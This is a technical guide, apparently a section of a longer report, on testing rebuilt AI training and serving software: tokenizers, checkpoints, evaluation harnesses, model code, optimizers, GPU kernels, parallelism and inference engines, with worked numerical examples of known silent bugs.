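In reinforcement learning, decoding a model's output to text and encoding it again can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated. *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post by the developers of the training framework Agent Lightning on the blog of the inference engine vLLM, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, while the tokenizer encodes it as HAV + ING. If the training program receives only the text, it adjusts the model for tokens that the model never chose. The Agent Lightning and vLLM teams therefore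 added an option to vLLM that returns the original token numbers. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) says training programs should never encode text again after decoding it.

How often the numbers change depends on the model and the length of the text. *Look It Up* (2026) cites Yan and Murawaki's finding that, on Llama 2 7B, the problem typically affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, but 33.6% of 200-token texts had at least one affected token. Dong and Qin (2026) tested four newer models in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* and found changes in up to 5.2% of answers and 0.08% of tokens.

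The effect on training is less clear. Dong and Qin deliberately split about one token in 25 and found that this changed a training update about 56% as much as using a different batch did. That is a large effect, but they changed about 50 times as many tokens as their worst case of ordinary re-encoding did. In 18 pairs of longer runs with a tenth of the tokens split, the models trained on the original tokens finished ahead 14 times. Their average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the lead could be zero.

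A test of a rebuilt tokenizer should start with text, encode it, decode the result, and check that it matches the original. If the tokenizer normalises characters, the test should compare the result with the normalised text. For whole conversations, testers could copy the checker in LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which requires the markers between messages to match exactly but compares the text between them after decoding. This catches a missing marker or an extra space but allows harmless differences, such as "tide" being split into "ti" + "de".

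A rebuilt tokenizer with a perfect score on encoding can still have a poor vocabulary or run too slowly. A team that was given the merge list also hasn't shown that it could learn one. Tokenizers change so rarely that some laboratories may leave them out of a rebuild test.

### Checkpoint system

Testers can check a rebuilt checkpoint system by comparing an interrupted training run with an uninterrupted run of the same program. They might train for 200 steps, then repeat the run but stop it after step 100, start a new process, load the checkpoint and continue. If the seeds, kernels and order of addition are fixed, the losses and weights from steps 101 to 200 should match bit for bit across the two runs.

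To pass, the team has to work out everything that affects the next step:

- the weights
- the optimizer's state, which for AdamW means two running averages for each weight and a count of steps
- the position in the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the learning rate changes during training
- the state of every random-number generator
- the position in the data

The last item, the program's place in the training data, takes more than one number to record. OPEN-1B's checkpoints record how many documents training has used from each source, how many times it has gone through each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and the row that was unfinished when the run stopped. A program that loses its place may train on the same data again, which *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (2022) warns can reduce performance and cause memorisation.

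Faults in resuming a training run are easy to miss because the run carries on. Wen and colleagues found five silent faults, which involved the learning-rate schedule, the data position, the optimizer's step count and an embedding table split among GPUs. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the program did not restore the step count. After the restart, the loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

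A lost step count does damage because AdamW's running averages start at zero and are too small early in training. The optimizer corrects them as follows:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Here m is the running average of a weight's gradients, v is the running average of their squares, t is the step count, and β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change. The size of the step is proportional to m̂ / √v̂. Late in training, both divisors are close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect. If β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.95, which are common choices, and t returns to 1 after a restart, the program multiplies m by 10 and √v by about 4.5. Neither needs correcting by then, so the first step is about 2.2 times too large. By the sixth step the error is under 10%, but the earlier steps have already moved the weights to the wrong values.

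Testers should compare the saved and loaded states as well as the training steps that follow. Wen and colleagues compare each GPU's state just after loading with its state just after saving, which shows exactly which component is wrong. They also check a model's initial loading by first filling every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so that any weight the program fails to load stands out. Comparing states can't reveal something the team never thought to save, but continuing the run can, if the missing item affects one of the later steps.

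Testers should stop some runs partway through a pass over the data, because a program that loses its unfinished row could pass the test if they always stop at the end. They should also kill the process while it is writing a checkpoint and confirm that the previous checkpoint still works.

Checkpoint systems often convert weights from one format to another, and errors in the conversion may not stop the program. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices in all 32 of the model's experts, which are subnetworks that each handle some of the tokens. The matrices were square, so a check of their dimensions missed the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell, and the run passed Wen and colleagues' checks for stable training. To test for errors in exporting, they train for one step with a learning rate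 of zero, export the model, and require the exported weights to equal the originals.

#### Restoring onto a different number of GPUs

Laboratories sometimes have to resume training on fewer machines, perhaps because some have failed. Testers can still check part of this exactly. Once they join the pieces from all the GPUs, the restored weights and optimizer state should match the saved ones, and each step should use the same data.

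In OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues number every row of training data before dividing the rows among GPUs. With R GPUs, row m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Row 13 goes to GPU 5 when there are eight GPUs and to GPU 1 when there are four, but it belongs to the same training step either way. *Zephon* (2026) notes that the data loader Mosaic Streaming also keeps the overall order of samples when the number of GPUs changes.

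A different number of GPUs adds the gradients in a different order, so the next weights usually can't match exactly and testers need a tolerance for them. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge software requires a resumed run to stay within 1% of the uninterrupted one. That limit would have caught the fault in GLM-5.3-Flash at its worst, but it is 50 times the variation they measured between uninterrupted runs of that model. A tolerance based on measured variation would catch smaller faults.

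Some differences are harmless. Halfway through training Mellum2, its developers moved from 32 machines to 16 and saw a drop in a logged measure of how evenly the model spreads its work among experts. The drop occurred because the training framework calculated that measure differently on fewer machines, not because the model had changed.

Different hardware can produce exactly the same results if every machine is forced to add numbers in the same order. OPEN-1B's replay software does the work of each GPU in turn on one machine and reproduces a training step bit for bit. The software that makes this possible ran about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch on six machines, which is a serious drawback for real training but would be acceptable for a test of a few steps.

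A short test shows little about how a checkpoint system will perform at scale. A system that restores a small run perfectly might still take too long to save a large one, or fail when thousands of GPUs write to storage at once.

### Evaluation harness

Testers can check most of a rebuilt evaluation harness without running a model. They take the old harness's recorded prompts, answers and scores. The rebuilt harness must produce the same prompts, character for character, and give every recorded answer the same score. Comparing only average scores could miss errors, because a right answer marked wrong and a wrong answer marked right would cancel out.

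The recordings should include awkward answers, such as an empty one, one that hit the length limit, and one that names the wrong option before correcting itself. When a model acts on a computer, the text of its answer may not be enough to mark the task. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose output states that a flight is booked, though the database may contain no booking. Testers therefore also need to save the final state of the database.

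The prompts and the scoring method both belong in the interface, as a case from 2023 shows. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower scores on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test, which used slightly different prompts and different ways of deciding which answer a model had chosen.

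| Implementation | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from Berkeley | The most probable of the letters A to D | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| HELM, from Stanford | The letter that the model writes | 0.637 | 0.571 |
| EleutherAI's harness | The most probable full answer, including its text | 0.488 | 0.527 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 percentage points lower under EleutherAI's harness and fell behind Falcon-40B. A team told only to "implement MMLU" could reasonably have chosen any of the three methods. EleutherAI later changed its version to match the original.

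The same leaderboard also gives an example of a silent fault. A user reported in a Hugging Face discussion that the harness had a tokenization problem, apparently in how it encoded a question and its answer, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. The scores still looked believable. Replaying recorded answers as text would not have revealed this fault, so for tests that use probabilities, testers should also compare the token IDs that the harness sends to the model.

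#### Live runs

A live run checks the connection to the model, but its score varies between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of tokens.

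Testers can reduce this noise by repeating the runs. If each harness runs k times and single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of:

s × √(2/k)

With s = 1.5 and one run each, this is about 2.1 points, so two identical harnesses could differ by 4 points by chance. With ten runs each, it falls to about 0.7, and a difference of more than about 1.3 points would be suspicious.

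Repeating the runs doesn't help if the two harnesses run on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which appeared by early February 2026, describes running the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on computing resources, with the same model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

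The gap had two causes. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or processor use, and 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, probably because most of those tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by 1.6 points, because the model could use more demanding methods. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages, which worked only when they had enough memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

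In a rebuild test, both harnesses must therefore run on the same kind of machine with the same limits. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the system stops it. Terminal-Bench has since adopted the idea. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits the engineer who wrote Anthropic's study with the method for calibrating the benchmark's resources.

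The interface must also specify how to score tasks that fail to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but if the missing 23 count as failures, it scores 66.8%. A rebuilt harness could therefore differ from the original by about three percentage points even if it marks every solution correctly.

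Even a perfect match with the old harness doesn't prove that the scores are valid. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, are broken. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 of its tasks for version 2.1, after which some previously unsolved tasks were solved. A rebuilt harness that reproduced all the old scores would also reproduce the effects of such errors, which is a particular concern when a laboratory uses the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. Testers can guard against this by including some hand-marked answers and requiring the rebuilt harness to agree with those marks, even where the old one did not.

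## How would one test rebuilt model code, optimizers, GPU kernels, parallelism or inference engines?

These five layers do most of the arithmetic in training and serving, so testers usually have to allow a numerical tolerance when comparing a rebuilt layer with the original. They should compare numbers early, before small differences grow into different weights or different text.

| Layer | Task | Reference | Pass mark |
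|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Load the existing weights and score fixed texts | The original model in 32-bit arithmetic | Scores within measured rounding noise at every position |
| Optimizer | Apply a recorded series of gradients | Slow code in 64-bit arithmetic | The same change in every weight, to within rounding |
| Kernels | Run one operation on inputs from production | A plain version of the operation | Errors no larger than rounding, both alone and in a full model |
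| Parallelism | Run one training step on several GPUs | The same step on one GPU | The same loss and gradients, to within rounding |
| Inference engine | Answer recorded requests, alone and in mixed batches | The model code, with no cache or batching | The same next-token scores in every batch, to within rounding |

### Model code

The team receives the weight files and a description of the model, and writes code that loads the weights and runs the model. Testers give the original and the rebuilt model the same token IDs and compare their logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Each position has one logit per vocabulary entry, so a nanochat row of 2,048 tokens, with a vocabulary of about 65,000, gives over 130 million numbers to compare.

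Comparing the models' written answers would be much less useful. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so one rounding difference at a near tie between two candidate tokens can change the rest of the answer. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *FastKernels*, a benchmark for GPU kernels, that even two correct runs can diverge this way. They give both versions the reference's tokens and count the positions where the versions prefer different next tokens, so an early disagreement can't affect later comparisons.

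Such comparisons work for nearly all public model designs. Oliaro and colleagues reimplemented the 499 designs in Hugging Face's Transformers library from their own set of operations, and 472 matched the originals within tolerance. But they ran only a few inputs through each design, and some of the models had random weights.

Trained weights make a better test than freshly initialized ones. In a new model, the scale factors in normalization layers are typically 1 and bias terms are 0, so code that omits them still gives the right answer. The test should also include long texts. If some blocks of the model may look back only 1,024 tokens, a 500-token text can't show whether the team implemented that limit.

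This test would have caught the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b, because the logits would have been wrong on the first text.

Testers can also check that the model doesn't use later tokens, without needing a reference, by changing the last token of a text and confirming that the logits at all earlier positions stay the same. A model that has access to the next token during training reaches a very low loss by copying it, but then generates poor text because the next token doesn't exist yet.

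PyTorch normally derives the gradients from the forward calculation, so correct model code gives correct gradients. If the team writes its own gradient code, testers can compare it with a numerical estimate:

gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

Here L is the loss, w is one weight and h is a small number. If L = w³, w = 2 and h = 0.01, the estimate is (8.120601 − 7.880599) / 0.02 = 12.0001, compared with a true gradient of 12. Testers should use 64-bit arithmetic, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors.

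### Optimizer

According to PyTorch's *AdamW* documentation, each step works as follows, where m and v are again the running averages of a weight's gradients and of their squares:

1. w ← w − η × λ × w
2. m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g
3. v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²
4. w ← w − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The first line is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at a rate set by λ. In the last line, m̂ and v̂ are the averages, corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. PyTorch's default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 0.00000001 and λ = 0.01.

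Suppose a weight starts at 0.5 and receives gradients of 0.2 and then −0.1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight after decay | 0.499995 | 0.498990 |
| m | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| v | 0.00004 | 0.00004996 |
| m̂ | 0.2 | 0.0421 |
| √v̂ | 0.2 | 0.1581 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.001 | 0.000266 |
| New weight | 0.498995 | 0.498724 |

The second gradient would raise the weight if the optimizer used it alone. The weight still falls because the running average remains positive.

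A test needs more than one step. In the first step, m̂ / √v̂ is 1 for any positive gradient that isn't tiny, so a gradient of 200 would also have moved the weight by 0.001. Later steps depend on how the gradients change, but multiplying them all by the same factor still barely affects the updates. An optimizer test therefore can't detect a fault that makes every gradient 16 times too large, so testers have to check the gradients separately.

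Testers should compare changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves. A team might confuse AdamW with the older Adam optimizer, which often applies weight decay by adding λ × w to the gradient. The gradient in step 1 would then be 0.205, and the weight would move to 0.499000 instead of AdamW's 0.498995. The two weights differ by only 0.001%, which a loose tolerance would allow, but the changes from 0.5 are 0.001000 and 0.001005, which differ by 0.5%.

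For the main test, testers could record the gradients from 1,000 steps of real training and feed them to both optimizers. Any error in the running averages or step count would then have time to build up without changing later gradients. The rebuilt optimizer should store weights in the same number format as real training. That would expose the fault where small AdamW updates disappeared in bfloat16.

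A shorter live run should follow. In live training, slightly different weights produce different gradients, so the tolerance has to be wider. Testers can set the tolerance by repeating the old optimizer's run several times and measuring how much the results vary.

#### The gradient accumulation bug

Gradient accumulation lets a program train on a batch that is too large for a GPU's memory. The program processes the batch in smaller pieces, or mini-batches, and adds up their gradients before the optimizer changes any weights. The result should match that of processing the whole batch at once, but in several common training libraries it didn't.

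Suppose the first mini-batch has ten tokens with a loss of 4 each, and the second has ninety tokens with a loss of 2 each. The correct average is:

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

The libraries averaged each mini-batch separately and then averaged the two results:

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

Each token in the short mini-batch therefore had nine times as much influence as a token in the long one.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) says that a researcher first found the problem in 2021 and that another rediscovered it in October 2024. Many people had blamed rounding. Unsloth, which makes training software, trained on batches of 16 texts and varied how many pieces it split each batch into. The more pieces it used, the higher the loss. When it removed the division by the token count, all the loss curves matched, so the division was the cause.

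The fault also changed the trained weights. Unsloth measured the distance between each run's weights and those from whole-batch training as the square root of the summed squared differences. This distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the batch was split into more pieces. Unsloth attributed 0.0068 to ordinary rounding.

Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss. If the ten tokens had a loss of 2 and the ninety had a loss of 4, the correct average would be 3.8 and the faulty one would still be 3.0. Testers therefore have to check for losses that are too low as well as too high.

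The fix is to count the prediction targets in all the mini-batches first, then divide each mini-batch's summed loss by that total. In the example, the mini-batches contribute 40/100 and 180/100, which add up to 2.2. Within days, Unsloth worked with Hugging Face on a fix for Hugging Face's training library. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* guide says that users who write their own loss function must include the count, or the library divides by the number of mini-batches. The old error can therefore return in custom code.

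The developers later found that their count was slightly too high. It included the first token of each text, which is never a prediction target because nothing comes before it. For a ten-token text, dividing by 10 instead of 9 makes the loss 10% too low. The correction, Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as a co-author.

Testers can check for both faults by processing eight texts of very different lengths, first together and then one at a time, and comparing the gradients with a hand-calculated average. Texts of equal length would hide the original bug. nanochat's pretraining would give the right answer even with the faulty method, because its packed rows all have the same number of tokens, but training on conversations might not.

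### Kernels

Attention is a good operation for a kernel test because the fast version differs so much from the obvious one. Each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To process a token, the model multiplies its query by the key of each visible token to get a score s for each. It then averages the values v, giving each one a weight proportional to e^s:

output = Σ e^s × v / Σ e^s

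A plain attention program stores all the scores before using them. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that could mean a table of 10 billion scores for each of the model's many attention calculations. Fast kernels such as Flash Attention process the keys and values in blocks and never store the whole table.

The kernel keeps three running results: M, the largest score so far; S, the sum of the exponentials; and O, the weighted sum of the values. It subtracts M from every score before taking the exponential, because e^89 is already too large for a 32-bit number. For each new block, it does the following:

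1. Find the new maximum, M′.
2. Multiply S and O by e^(M − M′), so that they are relative to the new maximum.
3. Add e^(s − M′) to S and e^(s − M′) × v to O for each token in the block.

After the last block, the output is O / S.

Suppose four tokens have scores 0, ln 2, ln 4 and 0, and values 8, 4, 2 and 16. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2, 4 and 1, so the plain calculation gives (8 + 8 + 8 + 16) / 8 = 5. The kernel processes the tokens in two blocks of two. After the first block, the maximum score is M = ln 2, the sum of the weights is S = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the weighted sum of the values is O = 0.5 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8. The second block raises the maximum to ln 4, so the kernel halves S to 0.75 and O to 4. Adding the second block gives S = 0.75 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 and O = 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, so the output is 10 / 2 = 5, the same as in the plain calculation.

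If the programmer forgot to halve the sums, the output would be 14 / 2.75, or about 5.09. The mistake has no effect when the largest score is in the first block, so a test needs inputs where later blocks contain larger scores.

Testers should compare the rebuilt code against a plain version that runs in 32-bit arithmetic or better, and check the direction of the errors as well as their size. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) investigated a long-standing failure of training with Flash Attention in bfloat16. The rounding errors tended to go the same way, so they accumulated in the weights instead of cancelling out. A small change that reduced this bias made training stable. If 10,000 independent errors have no bias, their average should be about 1% of their typical size. A much larger average would be suspicious even if every error were within the tolerance.

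#### Which inputs to test

Kernels often use different code for different array dimensions, so a kernel that works for 4,096 tokens may fail for 17. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million calls while running real models on real requests. Merging repeated calls left about 87,700 distinct cases. For each operation, they tested up to five of these, including the smallest, median and largest, for 582 tests in all. They generated most of the numbers in the arrays, but replayed real data for operations whose behaviour depends on the data, such as sending tokens to a model's experts.

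The results also show that kernels can pass isolated tests and still fail in a full model. Five AI agents each wrote kernels for 11 models in two ways, producing 110 sets. Every kernel in a set passed its own tests and was at least as fast as the existing one. Only 22 of the 110 sets ran correctly when the researchers put the unchanged kernels into the full models.

Most of the identified failures were obvious, such as a crash on an untested shape or a conflict with PyTorch's compiler. In the silent failures, some sets passed every kernel test but made an image model produce textures instead of pictures.

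Kernels could also fail in combination. The agents had produced 71 versions of whole layers that worked on top of the existing lower-level kernels. When each agent's own lower-level kernels were used instead, 26 of the 71 gave wrong results. When the agents finished the lower-level kernels first and then rewrote the layers on top of them, they produced 80 correct layers instead of 45. A rebuild test could use the same order.

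Scores for isolated kernels could mislead a laboratory about people as well as AI agents. When Oliaro and colleagues tested kernels separately, Claude Code matched or beat a rival agent, KDA, at every level. After they removed the kernels that broke a model, all 11 models worked with KDA's remaining kernels, but only six worked with Claude Code's. People may make different mistakes from these agents, which were also trying to write faster kernels than the existing ones. Still, a test that misses a crash on an unusual shape would miss it whether a person or an agent wrote the kernel.

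For the full-model test, the researchers set the tolerance by running the existing kernels again in a fresh process, recompiling everything. A new set of kernels gets a full score of 1 if it disagrees with the reference no more than that second run usually did. The score falls linearly to zero at 50% disagreement, and a model passes with an average score of 0.9. This is generous, because if the ordinary disagreement is 2% of tokens, a model can pass while disagreeing on almost 7%. Testers who only want to know whether a rebuild is faithful should set a tolerance much closer to the measured noise.

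#### Faults in the compiler

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns ordinary model code into fast kernels. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that gave wrong results without a crash or warning. One stopped a training run of the language model OLMo from converging.

The researchers then ran five existing testing tools on 77 of the bugs that they could reproduce. Together the tools found 26.

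| Where the bug was | Bugs studied | Bugs in the tool test | Found by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating mathematical operations | 44 | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Recording or reusing the model's calculation | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 3 |

In one bug, a program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler reused an outdated calculation. The usual test would have missed this bug because it compares compiled and uncompiled results only once. Triggering a memory bug often took two steps, giving part of an array a second name and then changing the array under that name.

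For 13 of the 16 missed bugs in mathematical operations, the tools had tested the operation, but not with the extreme value or setting that triggered the bug. Li and colleagues built a tool that alters existing tests to resemble past bugs, and it found 23 new bugs.

Testers should call each rebuilt kernel many times, change its inputs between calls, and include empty arrays, very large values and arrays that share memory. They should run the reference without the compiler, because otherwise the same compiler fault could affect both sides of the comparison.

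### Parallelism

A matrix product small enough to do by hand shows where GPUs need to communicate. Let the input be x = [1 2], and let the weight matrix W have the rows [1 2] and [3 4]. Then:

x × W = [1 × 1 + 2 × 3, 1 × 2 + 2 × 4] = [7 10]

Two GPUs can divide W by columns or by rows.

- **By columns:** GPU 0 holds the column (1, 3) and GPU 1 holds (2, 4). Both receive the whole input. GPU 0 calculates 7 and GPU 1 calculates 10, so there is nothing to add.
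- **By rows:** GPU 0 holds the row [1 2] and receives only the input 1, which gives [1 2]. GPU 1 holds [3 4] and receives the input 2, which gives [6 8]. The GPUs have to add these results to get [7 10].

The backward pass reverses this. If the gradient of the loss is 1 for each of the two outputs, the gradients for the two inputs are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7. With W divided by columns, GPU 0 calculates [1 3] and GPU 1 calculates [2 4], and they must add these to get [3 7]. With W divided by rows, each GPU can calculate the gradient for its own input without communicating.

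If a programmer forgets the backward addition in the column version, the output is still [7 10] and the loss is correct. But the layers before this one receive the wrong gradients, and training gradually gets worse. TTrace found missing communications in real training code, so testers have to compare gradients even when the losses match.

Testers can compare the gradients from a multi-GPU run with those from a single GPU, as TTrace does. If the model doesn't fit on one GPU, they can test a version with fewer and smaller layers, split across GPUs in the same way as the full model.

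Testers can also check matrix operations exactly by using small whole numbers as inputs. bfloat16 represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, so if all the products and partial sums stay in that range, the order of addition can't change the result. The output must then match the expected result exactly, and any difference means that a piece is missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. Testers still need ordinary inputs to find rounding faults.

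The averaging mistake from gradient accumulation can also occur here. If one GPU has ten tokens and another has ninety, averaging their two mean losses again gives 3.0 instead of 2.2. The test batch should therefore contain a different number of targets on each GPU. Testers should also try several numbers of GPUs, and array sizes that don't divide evenly among them.

Comparing the text of finished answers would not work as a test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses, even when it always picks the most probable token. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

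An engineer can avoid these rounding differences by fixing the order of addition. For example, a program can always add four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d). The rounding is then the same whether one GPU does all three additions or two GPUs add one pair each and then combine the results. *CoRun* (2026) describes kernels that apply a fixed tree of additions like this both within and between GPUs. A team that used them could be tested on whether its results match exactly across different numbers of GPUs.

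#### Speed needs its own pass mark

Parallel code exists to make training faster, so testers have to measure speed as well as correctness. They should report the two separately, because a slow but correct version is useful in an emergency, unlike a fast one with wrong gradients. The laboratory could use the slow version for a smaller model or as a reference for checking other code.

By default, Oliaro and colleagues rank kernel agents by multiplying speed, correctness and the share of models that work, so a gain in speed can make up for some errors. They also publish the three numbers separately. A rebuild test should measure speed only after the team's code passes a correctness check.

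The required speed should depend on the emergency the laboratory is planning for. If a training run normally takes three weeks, code at a fifth of the usual speed would need 15 weeks, which might be acceptable for a safety investigation but not for a commercial release. Testers should measure the whole training step, because a kernel that is 1.5 times faster on one GPU can still slow the full model when it has to run alongside communication between GPUs.

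### Inference engine

The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which don't change because no token depends on the ones after it. An engine that starts from one token and makes 1,000 predictions processes 1,000 positions with the cache and 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 without it.

An engine also saves time by batching, or running several users' requests together. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every step, and it can use each read for many requests. New requests join the batch as others finish, so a request may share the GPU with 3 others for one token and 60 for the next.

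Batching is also the main reason why the same question can get different answers even when the model always picks its most probable token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that these differences mostly don't come from GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. The kernels that run a language model normally give identical results when all their inputs, including the rest of the batch, are the same.

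A request's scores can vary with the batch size. In a large batch, each processing core on the GPU can do the whole sum for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results. The new order of addition changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the system, so one user's request can slightly change another's scores.

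Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The laboratory then used batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order in every batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The attention kernel does this by dividing the stored keys into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. For example, it divides 1,000 keys into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, regardless of the batch.

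This made the engine slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the slowdown to about 34% in the inference engine SGLang. But in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible results forced its whole batch to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

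Newer systems try to keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* pads batches to a repeatable size, so the engine can use the same kernels in the same way every time. *Detent* (2026) notes that an engine may also choose kernels based on the batch, which can change the order of addition even when each kernel is batch-invariant. It holds constant the information the engine uses to choose, and runs at close to normal speed.

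#### Testing a rebuilt engine

Testers should first send recorded requests to the rebuilt engine one at a time. The reference is the model code, which processes each whole text without a cache. As in the model code test, testers supply the reference's tokens and compare the next-token scores at every position. If the scores are right only up to a certain length, the cache is a likely cause.

They should then repeat each request in batches of many sizes, in different positions, and alongside both short and long requests. The engine should also process some prompts all at once and others in pieces. Two or three batch sizes are not enough. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that in the engine vLLM, some groups of batch sizes give identical outputs even though others don't. A test that used only sizes from one such group would wrongly suggest that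 batch size doesn't affect the output.

If the rebuilt engine has batch-invariant kernels, testers can require a request to get exactly the same scores in every batch. Real faults are then much easier to see, because rounding can't explain a difference. These kernels are slower, but that matters little in a test. With ordinary kernels, testers have to allow some difference, and a mix-up between requests could affect too few tokens to exceed a limit on the average difference. Testers can look for mix-ups by putting a different made-up word in each request and searching for it in the answers to the others.

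Silent faults are common in existing inference engines. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of the bugs in five engines caused no crash. It lists warning signs such as garbled characters, repeated text and answers of abnormal length, which a simple program can search for. But in *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, the most common symptom was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests, which accounted for about 44% of the reports. *Ekka* traced the errors to the engine's own framework, the model code, the kernels and numerical precision, so testers can't tell from a poor score alone which layer to repair.

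The step that picks a token needs its own test, because an engine can calculate the right probabilities and still choose tokens incorrectly. Testers can bypass the model and supply fixed probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.2 should appear about 2,000 times in 10,000 draws. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40, so a count below 1,880 or above 2,120 would be suspicious. Testers should repeat this for each sampling setting the engine offers. For the setting that always takes the most probable token, even one different choice is a failure.

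## Which faults appear only when the parts are joined?

Rebuilt layers can each pass their own tests and still fail together. One layer may output data in a form the next can't use, two steps may run in the wrong order, or small differences may add up. Nobody appears to have counted how many faults in AI software are of this kind, but studies of bug reports show that they occur and can take a lot of work to trace.

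### Where the faults are

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 fixed bugs in three packages that spread large models over many GPUs. DeepSpeed had 168 of them, Colossal-AI had 131 and Megatron-LM had nine. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong behaviour and failed builds. The most common causes were misuse of programming interfaces, wrong settings, incorrect implementations and missing checks on inputs. Almost every cause could produce any of the main symptoms, so it is hard to tell from a symptom which layer needs repair.

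About 48% of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, but a single-layer test can miss a fault that takes only a few lines to fix. In Megatron-LM, an attention calculation crashed when users placed successive parts of the model on different groups of GPUs. Data arriving from another GPU could have a different layout in memory, which the attention code couldn't handle. Developers fixed this by replacing a PyTorch function with one that accepts either layout. In a DeepSpeed bug, the program updated the learning rate only after the optimizer had taken its step, so the optimizer used a default value. The optimizer and the code that set the learning rate could each have passed their own tests.

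Other bugs took much longer. About 6% stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. In one DeepSpeed case, users saw warnings about a feature they had switched off. The real cause was in the communication code, which sent numbers in one 16-bit format as if they were in another and so produced infinite gradients. In Colossal-AI, a custom rule for dividing a model's layers among GPUs made several parts of the program inconsistent with one another. Five developers spent about three and a half months on the fix, which changed 14 files.

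The sample contains only bugs that users reported and developers fixed. Crashes are easier to notice than wrong results, so the sample probably underrepresents silent faults.

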